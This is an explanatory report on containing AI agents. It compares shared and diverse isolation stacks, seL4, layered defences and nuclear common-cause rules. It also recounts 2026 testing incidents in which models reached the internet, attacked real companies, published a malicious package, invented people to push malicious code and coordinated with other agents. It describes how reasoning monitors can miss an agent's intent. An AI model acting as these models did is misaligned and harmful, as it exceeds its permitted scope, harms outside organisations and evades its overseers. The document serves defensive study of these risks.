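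Machines that run the same software can also share attack alerts. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that copies of a program split the monitoring for flaws and attacks, and that each copy alert the rest when it detects one. This can protect copies that are attacked later, but not the first one attacked.

### How well shared code gets reviewed

If everyone uses the same code, more people have a reason to inspect it, and one repair serves them all. The evidence is stronger for the benefit of shared repairs than for the benefit of extra inspection. Heartbleed and Log4Shell both went unnoticed for years in widely used code. In 2026 Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code.

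Lipner and Schmidt had explained why this happens in the same article that defended standardisation. Linux and Unix systems from apparently independent suppliers contained the same components with the same flaws, and users assumed that "someone else" had reviewed the code. They concluded that customers should buy from a strong supplier with a reputation to lose. The record of Windows in the years of Nimda and Slammer gives that argument little support. Finding flaws depends on how many skilled people are paid to look for them, and a large number of users does not guarantee that there are any.

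Even well-paid reviewers cannot read all of Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code that developers change constantly. In *Monoculture on the Potomac*, Udell agreed with a comment in The Register, a technology news site, that a monoculture need not be dangerous if its basic design is sound. Anyone relying on this argument has to show that the design is sound and that the code follows it, which is feasible only if the shared part is very small.

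### The seL4 proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what no other program can do safely and leaves the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, to ordinary programs. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts it at about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the effort of verifying it at about 22 person-years.

Programs on seL4 have no authority by default. According to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), a program can act on an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is an unforgeable reference that also specifies what the holder may do. The kernel keeps capabilities in memory that no program can map, so a hostile program cannot make its own.

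The proof consists of several theorems, which the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked. The developers proved that the kernel's C code does what its abstract specification requires. They also proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and confidentiality, meaning that it can learn only what they allow it to read. The seL4 project notes that these results also rule out whole classes of common mistakes, including buffer overflows. This is much stronger than testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tries.

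The proof in Klein et al. (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, has since removed the compiler from that list with a tool that checks the compiled kernel at moderate optimisation levels, but the other assumptions remain. Some devices can write to memory without going through the kernel, so seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* requires engineers either to verify the drivers of such devices or to put a verified component in front of them. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long operations take.

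The proofs also apply only to certain processors and configurations. June Andronick of the seL4 project warned in the talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. For example, the eight-component system in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) runs on a version of seL4 that includes unverified start-up code, drivers and platform code.

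An AI agent that writes software needs a shell, Python and a browser. seL4 provides none of them, so an operator would probably run Linux as a guest on top of it. A hostile agent might then take over the guest, but seL4's proof would be a good reason to expect the agent to get no further. However, a kernel enforces whatever permissions the operator grants, so even a perfect kernel underneath Anthropic's proxy would have let the user's files go to the approved destination.

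Uniformity is especially useful for seL4 because its proof took 22 person-years, and that work does the most good when everyone uses the result. Uniformity still carries the usual risk of shared failure. If a processor breaks one of the proof's assumptions, it does so for every seL4 system that uses that processor.

Formal proof is taking less effort. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof about 1.6 million. The proof covers the compiled program byte by byte, but it still depends on an accurate model of the hardware and on a theorem that states the properties readers care about. This effort is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which proved different things about a different kernel. At 240 lines of proof per line of code, Linux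 would still need billions of lines of proof.

### Checking sandbox code with a solver

An easier approach is to look for one kind of mistake in existing code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox after testers told it to try. Blain (2026) responded in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* by proposing to check sandbox software before anyone puts a model inside it. His tool, COBALT, searches C and C++ code for calculations whose results may not fit in the space reserved for them. It turns each one into a formula and passes it to Z3, an automated solver. Z3 either finds an input that triggers the error or proves that no input can, within the limits of the formula.

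Blain applied the tool to the encryption library wolfSSL, the messaging server Mosquitto and two NASA flight-software frameworks. wolfSSL's developers confirmed the finding in their code and merged a fix, but did not confirm any security impact. A Mosquitto maintainer acknowledged another finding. Blain records only that he reported the NASA findings. This is decent evidence that the method can find real mistakes in production code.

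It is not evidence about AI sandboxes, because none of the four programs is one. Blain had no access to the code that Mythos escaped from, and Anthropic has not said what kind of flaw the model used. His claim that the tool would have caught the flaw holds only if the source code was available in a suitable form, the flaw was an arithmetic error and the tool's rules covered it. The formulas also model only fragments of a program, so a check elsewhere in the code may make a reported error impossible, and Blain did not measure how often that happens. Above all, a clean result rules out only a few types of error in the fragments that the tool examined, whereas the seL4 theorems cover everything the kernel does, subject to their assumptions.

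### A complex system beside a simple one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby described a way to use a small verified component without rebuilding everything around it in their 2012 paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. The paper considers two protective systems, either of which can bring a plant or vehicle to a safe state. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so engineers can only estimate how often it fails. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, and engineers estimate the probability that it has any.

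Littlewood and Rushby proved that if A fails on a random demand with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>, and B contains a fault with probability *p*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that both fail on that demand is at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. If A fails once in a thousand demands and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives. The bound holds even if a faulty B fails every time A does. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two complex channels, because a demand that is difficult for one may be difficult for the other.

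The two probabilities are estimates, and one misunderstanding could make both wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore added a third probability, for a shared cause that makes both channels useless. If that probability is 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%.

For AI containment, channel A could be an ordinary sandbox and channel B a small gateway that passes only messages of one fixed form to the model. The theorem concerns random demands, but an agent that has found a flaw in the sandbox will not act at random, so *p*<sub>A</sub> is effectively 1. The bound is then the 1% chance that the gateway has a fault. This is a thousand times worse than the figure for random demands, but it does not depend on how clever the agent is, because no input can exploit a gateway that has no faults. The bound also relies on the gateway staying simple, since each new message format or approved destination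 that users ask for makes a fault more likely.

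## The case for independent layers of defence

Littlewood and Rushby's calculation relies on one component that may have no faults. Few operators have such a component, and supporters of the third position do not count on getting one. They assume that any part of an isolation stack can fail, through a flaw, a wrong setting or a stolen password, and they arrange the stack so that a breach requires several unrelated failures. They accept that ten companies may all run Linux and Firecracker, as long as each company has another barrier against the agent when Linux or Firecracker fails.

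Security engineers call this defence in depth. The difficulty is making sure that the failures really are unrelated.

### When layers are independent

Suppose a company runs each agent in a microVM. A gateway on another machine blocks all but a few approved connections, and a monitoring program raises an alarm if the agent does something strange. A diagram of this system would show three defences, but in practice there may be fewer, and nobody would notice during normal use.

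The defences may contain the same code. The microVM's host and the gateway probably both run Linux, even if the gateway's supplier sells it as a sealed appliance. If the code that handles network traffic has a flaw, an agent may be able to exploit it on the host and then on the gateway.

Layers of defence may also accept the same credential. For convenience, the program that starts an agent can often change the agent's network rules too. Vercel lets a customer's program create a sandbox with full internet access, install packages, close the connection before untrusted code runs and reopen it later. Anyone who steals that program's credential can open the network without defeating the firewall.

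Separate credentials do not help much if one administrator holds them all. An administrator who enters them on a fake login page can quickly give an attacker access to every layer. An honest mistake can be just as damaging, since someone who wrongly believes that a workload needs internet access will allow it in every layer's settings.

Updates can also make several layers fail together. If one tool sends new settings to the hosts, the gateway and the monitor, a bad file can disable all three within minutes, much as CrowdStrike's file crashed machines around the world. If the monitor runs inside the microVM, where it can best observe the agent, an agent that takes over the guest kernel can stop it from reporting anything, and the company's staff would see no alerts and assume that all was well.

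Sometimes a layer is missing. Deno, another supplier of sandboxes, leaves outbound network access unrestricted unless the customer lists the permitted hosts. A developer who assumes that every sandbox includes a firewall could run agents with unrestricted access for months without any sign of trouble.

### OpenAI's recommendation and its changes

OpenAI adopted the third position after its agents reached the internet through a package server in July 2026. Its technical report concluded that operators should protect each security objective with overlapping, independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation. OpenAI also expected agents to attack these controls, and recommended giving the controls extra protection.

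The recommendation applies to each objective separately. If the objective is to keep an agent off the internet, either of two firewalls can block a connection, a sensor can detect one that gets through, and a shutdown tool can limit the damage. A stronger sandbox around the agent's files would not count towards this objective. Detection also achieves little unless it leads to action that limits the damage. In June, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged suspicious network scanning, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation causing it did not need to stop.

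OpenAI announced changes under all three headings. For prevention, it is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to a short list of destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached internet service that some workflows need. New controls are meant to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, such as package servers.

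To improve detection, OpenAI is adding sensors on the hosts, decoys that act as tripwires, and automated probes that check whether the controls still work. It has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company, and a way to end them automatically when nobody answers the page.

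OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Even so, such a monitor complements a sandbox well, because a kernel flaw that defeats the sandbox does not also make the model's reasoning look harmless. The monitor does, however, depend on the model writing down what it intends to do.

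Independence can also disappear over time. OpenAI warned that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open an unintended gap. It is therefore building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, instead of relying on a single review.

### How nuclear regulators analyse shared failures

Nuclear regulators have the oldest rules on this problem. A reactor's protection system reads sensors and shuts the reactor down when, for example, the temperature gets too high. It has several redundant divisions so that it still works if one fails, but if they all run the same software, one programming error can disable them all at once. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) dates concern about shared failures in protection systems to the mid-1960s. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor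 manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures.

Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), set a policy for digital systems in 1993. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a "diverse means" of performing that function or another suitable one, and document why the same failure was unlikely to affect the diverse means. The main control room also needed independent displays and manual controls so that people could act if the computers failed.

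The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes how the agency's reviewers should judge an applicant's analysis. It treats the plant as a series of "echelons of defense", all of which would have to fail before the public suffered unacceptable harm. For the most important systems, the applicant assumes that a hidden defect has disabled the redundant parts together, then shows what would keep the plant safe in each accident in its safety analysis. This doesn't require anyone to have found the defect or to know what it might be. Preckshot (1994) set out a method of this kind in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*.

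An applicant can rule out a shared failure by showing that the system contains enough diversity, but the conditions are strict:

- Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function without the other.
- The parts must not share a power supply, memory, data connection or communications module whose failure could disable the function.
- They must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both.
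- The operator must check periodically that each part still works.

The rule about maintenance tools is the nuclear counterpart of separate update channels. Another option is testing, but the tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program's logic. That is possible for a very simple device, but not for software as complex as Linux.

The policy became less strict in 2023. Veil told the NRC's staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) that an applicant now has to provide a diverse means only if the failure would contribute significantly to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. Dorman had proposed the change, arguing that digital design and risk analysis had matured. The staff wanted to keep the requirement for independent manual controls and declined an industry request to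 relax it on the basis of risk, but the commissioners let applicants propose an alternative if the plant would be comparably safe.

Dorman also acknowledged in the proposal that engineers did not have enough experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failures with confidence. Reviewers would therefore accept calculations that assume a pessimistic probability and show that the added risk is still small. For the most important systems, they would not accept a numerical argument that better design had made the failure less likely. Liu and Ma (2026), in a report for the NRC, still described assessing these failures as a challenge. There is a method for scoring how diverse a system is, but the NRC tells reviewers not to rely on it alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

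The rules may soon change again. A May 2025 executive order requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale, according to the Federal Register (2026).

Only part of nuclear practice transfers to AI. The NRC's analysis concerns defects that unusual plant conditions happen to trigger, whereas an agent may search for the trigger, so a low probability of accidental failure gives a sandbox operator little assurance. The method of assuming that a component has already failed transfers much better, because it does not depend on why the component failed. If OpenAI had assumed before July that agents controlled its package server, it would probably have noticed how little separated that server from the internet.

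### The same analysis of Vercel's design

Vercel has published enough about its sandbox for an outsider to try this analysis. The sandbox is a container inside a Firecracker microVM, with a firewall on the host. Vercel assumes the customer's code is hostile and has full control of the guest kernel. The firewall intercepts outgoing connections and address lookups, and checks each connection against the customer's list of approved destinations. It can also add a password or key to requests as they leave the microVM, so the program can use an outside service without holding a credential it could steal.

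The firewall is necessary because a microVM protects only the host and its other workloads. Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that a microVM alone cannot stop code from sending data out, probing internal services or attacking systems elsewhere on the internet.

| What fails | What still confines the program |
|---|---|
| The container, the guest kernel or both | Firecracker, KVM and the host's firewall |
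| A firewall rule, which allows too much | Firecracker and KVM still protect the host and other customers, but data can leave |
| Firecracker or KVM | Any limits that the host places on the escaped program; the firewall is on the same host |
| The customer's credential | Firecracker and KVM still protect other customers, but an intruder can change the network rules |

Vercel's design copes well with a hostile guest, which is the failure it should expect most often. But Vercel says that isolation holds only if both the microVM and the firewall hold. If the firewall fails, the microVM does not stop the customer's data from leaving, and an attacker who gains full control of the host can switch the firewall off. A second network control on a different machine, like the cluster-level controls that OpenAI announced, would still work in both cases. Vercel may have such a control, or monitoring that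 would catch an escape, without having described it publicly.

### The NIST control on heterogeneity

General US guidance on computer security is much less demanding than the NRC's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that organisations can choose from. One of them, SC-29 ("Heterogeneity"), is to use a diverse set of technologies for components that the organisation specifies. The catalogue gives largely the same reasons as Geer, but adds that diversity also protects against shared failures that an attacker causes by tampering with a supplier's product.

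SC-29 is optional. According to CSF Tools' *SC-29*, it is in none of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of safeguards for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation can therefore adopt the full high-impact baseline and still run one product everywhere.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes protections for AI data centres that could plausibly defeat the world's most capable state attackers. Its control *SC-29 Heterogeneity* requires at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every connection between facilities. This follows the "Rule of Two" of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. A flaw in one supplier's device does not expose the traffic, because the other device has encrypted it too.

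Here a single operator uses different products as layers. This works because encryption is a narrow job that two devices can do in sequence, each operating independently. Hypervisors are harder to combine because one would have to run inside the other, and the outer one would have to provide everything the inner one needs. The standard's entry for SC-29 covers only the encryption devices, so it does not call for a second hypervisor even at this level of security.

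### The objection that layers add code and false confidence

Like Birman and Schneider, NIST also warns in its text on SC-29 that diversity can lead to configuration mistakes. Critics of layering similarly object that every extra defence adds software with its own flaws and settings. OpenAI's package server is an awkward example for supporters of layers, because it was partly a protective measure. OpenAI had put it between the containers and the public package registries to reduce direct contact with the outside.

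A new layer can reduce risk less than expected if it has flaws of its own. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of letting an agent out in a year, and the operator adds a proxy that would stop nine out of ten of those escapes. This should reduce the risk to 0.1%. But the agent can send requests to the proxy from inside the sandbox, and there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in the proxy gives it another way out. The total risk is then about 0.6%, most of it from the proxy. If the chance of such a flaw were 0.9%, adding the proxy would not reduce the total risk.

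Supporters reply that this drawback depends on where the layer is. An agent can attack a package server or proxy from the moment it starts work, so each one adds a possible route out. A firewall that an agent can reach only after escaping its sandbox also adds code, but a flaw in it does not help an agent that is still inside. Operators should therefore give any service that agents use as little code and access as possible, and put further controls behind it.

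The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. Staff who believe that three defences back up a setting may take less care over it or treat an alarm as less urgent. One layer can also hide another's failure. If the outer firewall blocks everything, nobody may notice that the inner one stopped working months ago. The usual remedy is to test each layer in isolation, and to investigate any breach of a layer as an incident even if nothing got out. The NRC's periodic checks and OpenAI's automated probes both serve this purpose.

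The NRC also requires applicants to consider what happens if a protection system acts when it shouldn't. AI companies have a similar problem with automatic shutdown. If a monitor repeatedly stops long and expensive training runs by mistake, researchers will press to have it turned off, and the company will lose that layer of defence even though its diagrams still show it.

Testing layers one at a time can show that the second defence works when the first is switched off, but not that the second would survive the flaw that defeated the first.

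## How concentrated AI isolation is, in software and in suppliers

How far a single flaw could spread depends on which software and suppliers AI operators share. Outsiders can find out only part of this, because operators tend to describe the sandboxes they sell in more detail than the ones they use to test unreleased models. Many differently named products clearly use the same few open-source components. In 2026 it also emerged that four leading AI developers had used the same testing company, and that one error there had affected all four.

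### Components that operators have named

Vercel has described its sandbox in more detail than most companies have. Its Firecracker microVMs run on physical servers in Amazon's EC2 cloud, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. Vercel therefore depends on Amazon for both the servers and Firecracker, the program that divides them among customers.

Organisations that test frontier models have published less about their isolation software. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about a cybersecurity test that went wrong, mentions "virtual machine sandboxing" but does not name the hypervisor. Anthropic has asked its unreleased models to attack its "virtualization stack" so it can fix the weaknesses they find, but its account does not name the stack's products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers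 tests in an environment built by Irregular, an outside company, and identifies one part of it only as a container.

| Environment | Orchestrator | What confines the agent's programs | Hypervisor | Host kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Kubernetes | gVisor or a Kata Containers microVM | None needed for gVisor; KVM for Kata on Linux | Linux |
| Vercel Sandbox | Not stated | A container inside a Firecracker microVM | KVM | Linux |
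| Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests | Not stated | A sandbox of unstated design | A "virtualization stack" | Not stated |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Not stated | A virtual machine | Not stated | Not stated |
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic | Not stated | A container, in at least one test | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that these accounts do not name the component, though the operator may have named it elsewhere. Vercel's row is complete apart from the orchestrator because Firecracker runs only on Linux with KVM.

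Other commercial products use the same components. E2B built its agent sandboxes on Firecracker, and Modal built its service on gVisor. Docker normally starts containers through containerd and runc, which many Kubernetes machines also use. AISI's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, can run a sandbox in Docker, on Kubernetes or in a virtual machine managed by Proxmox, which uses QEMU and KVM. A customer who switches between these products gets a different supplier and interface, but the host usually still runs Linux.

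In a post for CNCF, Edera argued that every major AI lab with autonomous agents had independently decided to put hard boundaries around them, whereas most Kubernetes clusters run all their containers on a shared Linux kernel. Edera gave no figures for either claim. Even if the labs did reach the same design independently, they could still have built it from the same software. For example, two companies that separately decide to use microVMs will probably both use KVM.

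### Where the software differs

Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, runs the virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and comes with many versions of Windows. Edera builds its product on Xen, an open-source hypervisor older than KVM. Microsoft and the Xen developers wrote their hypervisors separately from KVM, so these products offer real implementation diversity.

Switching from KVM to another hypervisor, such as Xen, does not necessarily remove Linux. Xen normally relies on one privileged virtual machine to manage the hardware, and that machine usually runs Linux. Xen can also use QEMU, as many KVM systems do. An operator who replaces KVM with Xen is therefore no longer exposed to flaws in KVM, but may still be exposed to flaws in Linux and QEMU. The agent's own virtual machine will probably run Linux too, whichever hypervisor the operator chooses.

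Agents on personal computers add some variety. KVM is part of Linux, so a virtual machine on a Mac or Windows laptop has to use a different hypervisor, normally Apple's or Microsoft's. A company whose agent runs both on its own servers and on customers' laptops may therefore depend on three hypervisors without having planned to.

Language-level isolates are a larger departure. Cloudflare's Workers service, for example, runs programs from many customers inside one process. It relies mainly on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, to stop one customer's program from reading another's memory. Isolates start faster than microVMs and use less memory, but they cannot run arbitrary Linux programs, so a coding agent that needs a shell and a package installer would need something else as well. V8 is also widely shared, since Node.js, a common platform for server software, uses it too.

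Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, add another shared component. A coding agent often doesn't need a GPU in its sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere, but an agent that does machine-learning research may have to train models of its own. On machines with NVIDIA's GPUs, operators commonly install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to make the GPU available inside containers. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights before the container starts. A flaw in that part can let a hostile container take over the host, and NVIDIA has had to fix such flaws.

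Once the container is running, its requests to the GPU go to a driver in the host's kernel. gVisor passes a limited set of these requests to the same driver, so two operators who chose different sandboxes may share the driver as well as the toolkit. A virtual machine can avoid using the host's driver if the operator assigns it a whole GPU and puts the driver inside the guest. The operator must then trust the hardware that prevents the GPU from writing to memory outside the guest, and must clear the GPU before another customer uses it.

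### One testing company and four AI developers

AI developers often hire outside companies to test what unreleased models can do, including how well they can break into computers. Anthropic says it does this because outside partners offer a wider range of test environments than it could build alone, and because their assessments are independent. One of these companies, Irregular, did this work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) described Irregular as a three-year-old company based in Tel Aviv, with $80 million from investors and a valuation of $450 million in 2025.

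The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers remove the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models that they had no internet access, but the test machines had a working connection.

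The error went unnoticed for months and came to light because of a separate incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that incident on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it told Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported a case involving OpenAI's models on 29 July.

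| Developer | When the incidents happened | When the public learned of them | What the models broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | 30 July; the January case on 9 September | Three organisations, and other outside systems in January |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | One company |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | Three companies |

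Anthropic's first account described three incidents. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in the roughly one hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic initially made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

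In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It then scanned a far wider set of 481 million transcripts, including training and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further case as serious as these four. All four happened in tests built by the same partner.

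In OpenAI's case, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular told OpenAI that it had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished. OpenAI wrote that the model had not needed a sophisticated escape or a zero-day.

Meta has given the fewest details. According to Reuters (2026), it confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company after an error by Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report that identifies the model as Muse Spark. A Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective" in a statement to Osmonbekov (2026) for *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*.

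Google's incidents came from the same supplier, Irregular, which confirmed that the same security issues had affected the other developers (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A fictional company again shared its name with a real one, and Google's Gemini model stopped when it identified the systems it had entered as those of real companies. Google knew about the incidents by the end of July but believed it did not have to disclose them publicly (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). It confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the developers had disclosed the same problem separately.

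Irregular has consistently described the cause as simple. It said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". It told Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, that the way to the internet had been easy to find. These statements are credible partly because a sophisticated escape by a powerful model would have been easier for the company to excuse than a connection it should have closed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts agree that the cause was simple.

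They agree less about who was responsible. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic referred to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) relays an interview in which Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests. He added that the company fixed the problem the same day, presumably meaning the day it learned of the error, since Anthropic's first incident was in January.

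The full extent of the problem is unclear. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular in August whether any other clients had been affected, and a spokesperson declined to answer. Three affected developers were publicly known at the time, and Google later became the fourth. Some coverage has exaggerated Irregular's role. The Next Web and ITPro linked the company to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI has said the two cases are separate.

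### The AISI tests, where internet access was intentional

AISI had a similar-looking incident in the same month, but with a different cause. It deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' filters switched off. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

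In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

No agent broke out of a virtual machine or tried to, and none tried to attack AISI's other systems. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the related tests within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran.

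Agents in separate runs nevertheless influenced one another. One agent left messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. A stronger hypervisor could not have prevented this, because the agents influenced one another through a website that the test's network settings allowed them to reach.

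AISI also identified a configuration mistake. In some runs, errors in the task instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so these errors are only part of the explanation. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Open access had been tolerable for years, but with more capable models it became dangerous in every run that used it, even though the software had not changed.

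A routine check for unexpected internet access would have caught Irregular's error before the first test, but it would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the connection was working as planned. AISI needed someone to question the plan, or a gateway that allowed downloads but blocked most other activity. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) that it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and revised how it designs tests. It was then able to resume most evaluations.

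### Whether other software or other suppliers would have helped

Different kernels would not have prevented any of these incidents. Irregular could have given each of its four clients a different hypervisor, and all four would still have had an open connection to the internet. AISI's agents would have had the same access on Hyper-V as on KVM.

Anthropic's review of its own systems suggests that this pattern is not unique to Irregular. In recent internal tests that used its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a breach of outside systems. This supports the view from Birman and Schneider's workshop that attackers prefer bad configuration to software flaws, although Anthropic has not published a count and the evidence comes from one company.

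It would have helped more if the four developers had each hired a different testing company, because an error at one would probably have exposed only its own client. The Next Web argued that relying on one tester was the real risk, rather than the misconfiguration, and called for security standards for testing companies. As with different software products, though, the expected number of affected developers would be about the same if each tester were as careful as the shared one. A small tester with one client might well be less careful than a larger one.

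Sharing a tester had one advantage in the summer of 2026. Anthropic found the fault in its own records and told Irregular, which warned OpenAI two days later. With four separate testers, Anthropic's public statement would still have prompted the other developers to check, but nobody could have told them that their own test environment had the same fault. The advantage depended on someone finding the fault, which took about six months from the first known incident.

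A second safeguard, controlled by someone other than the tester, would have protected every developer, whichever tester it used. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its models' test runs, so it could have watched them for internet access without trusting Irregular's network settings. Instead, it mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the tests. Removing the usual filters also removed a protection that did not depend on the network. Anthropic later found that the filters on its commercial model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

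Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the case of the malicious package. Mythos 5 justified its attack by expressing the false belief that the environment was simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

A developer cannot count on the model's own restraint either. In July Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. Even the research model that stopped its attack may have done so by luck, since it continued attacking in most runs when Anthropic repeated parts of that test. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as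 intended.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow common rules. Under these rules, testers should verify the network isolation before each evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins, and confirm that the task has a permitted solution. They should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none. If every tester follows these rules, the mistake at Irregular should become much rarer. But the rules also give testers something new in common, so a safeguard missing from the rules may be missing at every tester.

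Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor, and does not plan to restore it until it has a new way of containing them. Similar trouble has since occurred at another company, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation. The agents did not reach any private data. A developer that had left Irregular for a different tester would have avoided Irregular's mistakes but still been exposed to the new tester's.

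## Whether the danger is one breach anywhere or many at once

Using separate isolation stacks, like using separate testing companies, makes it less likely that many operators fail together but more likely that at least one fails. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether a single breach would be catastrophic or only many at once.

### Ten operators and three arrangements

Suppose ten operators each face a 5% chance a year of a critical breach, in which an agent gets beyond the operator's control. Assume a breach of a shared stack affects everyone who uses it, and breaches of different stacks are independent.

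| | One shared stack | Two stacks, five operators on each | Ten independent stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operator has a breach | 5% | 9.75% | About 40% |
| At least three have one | 5% | 9.75% | About 1.2% |
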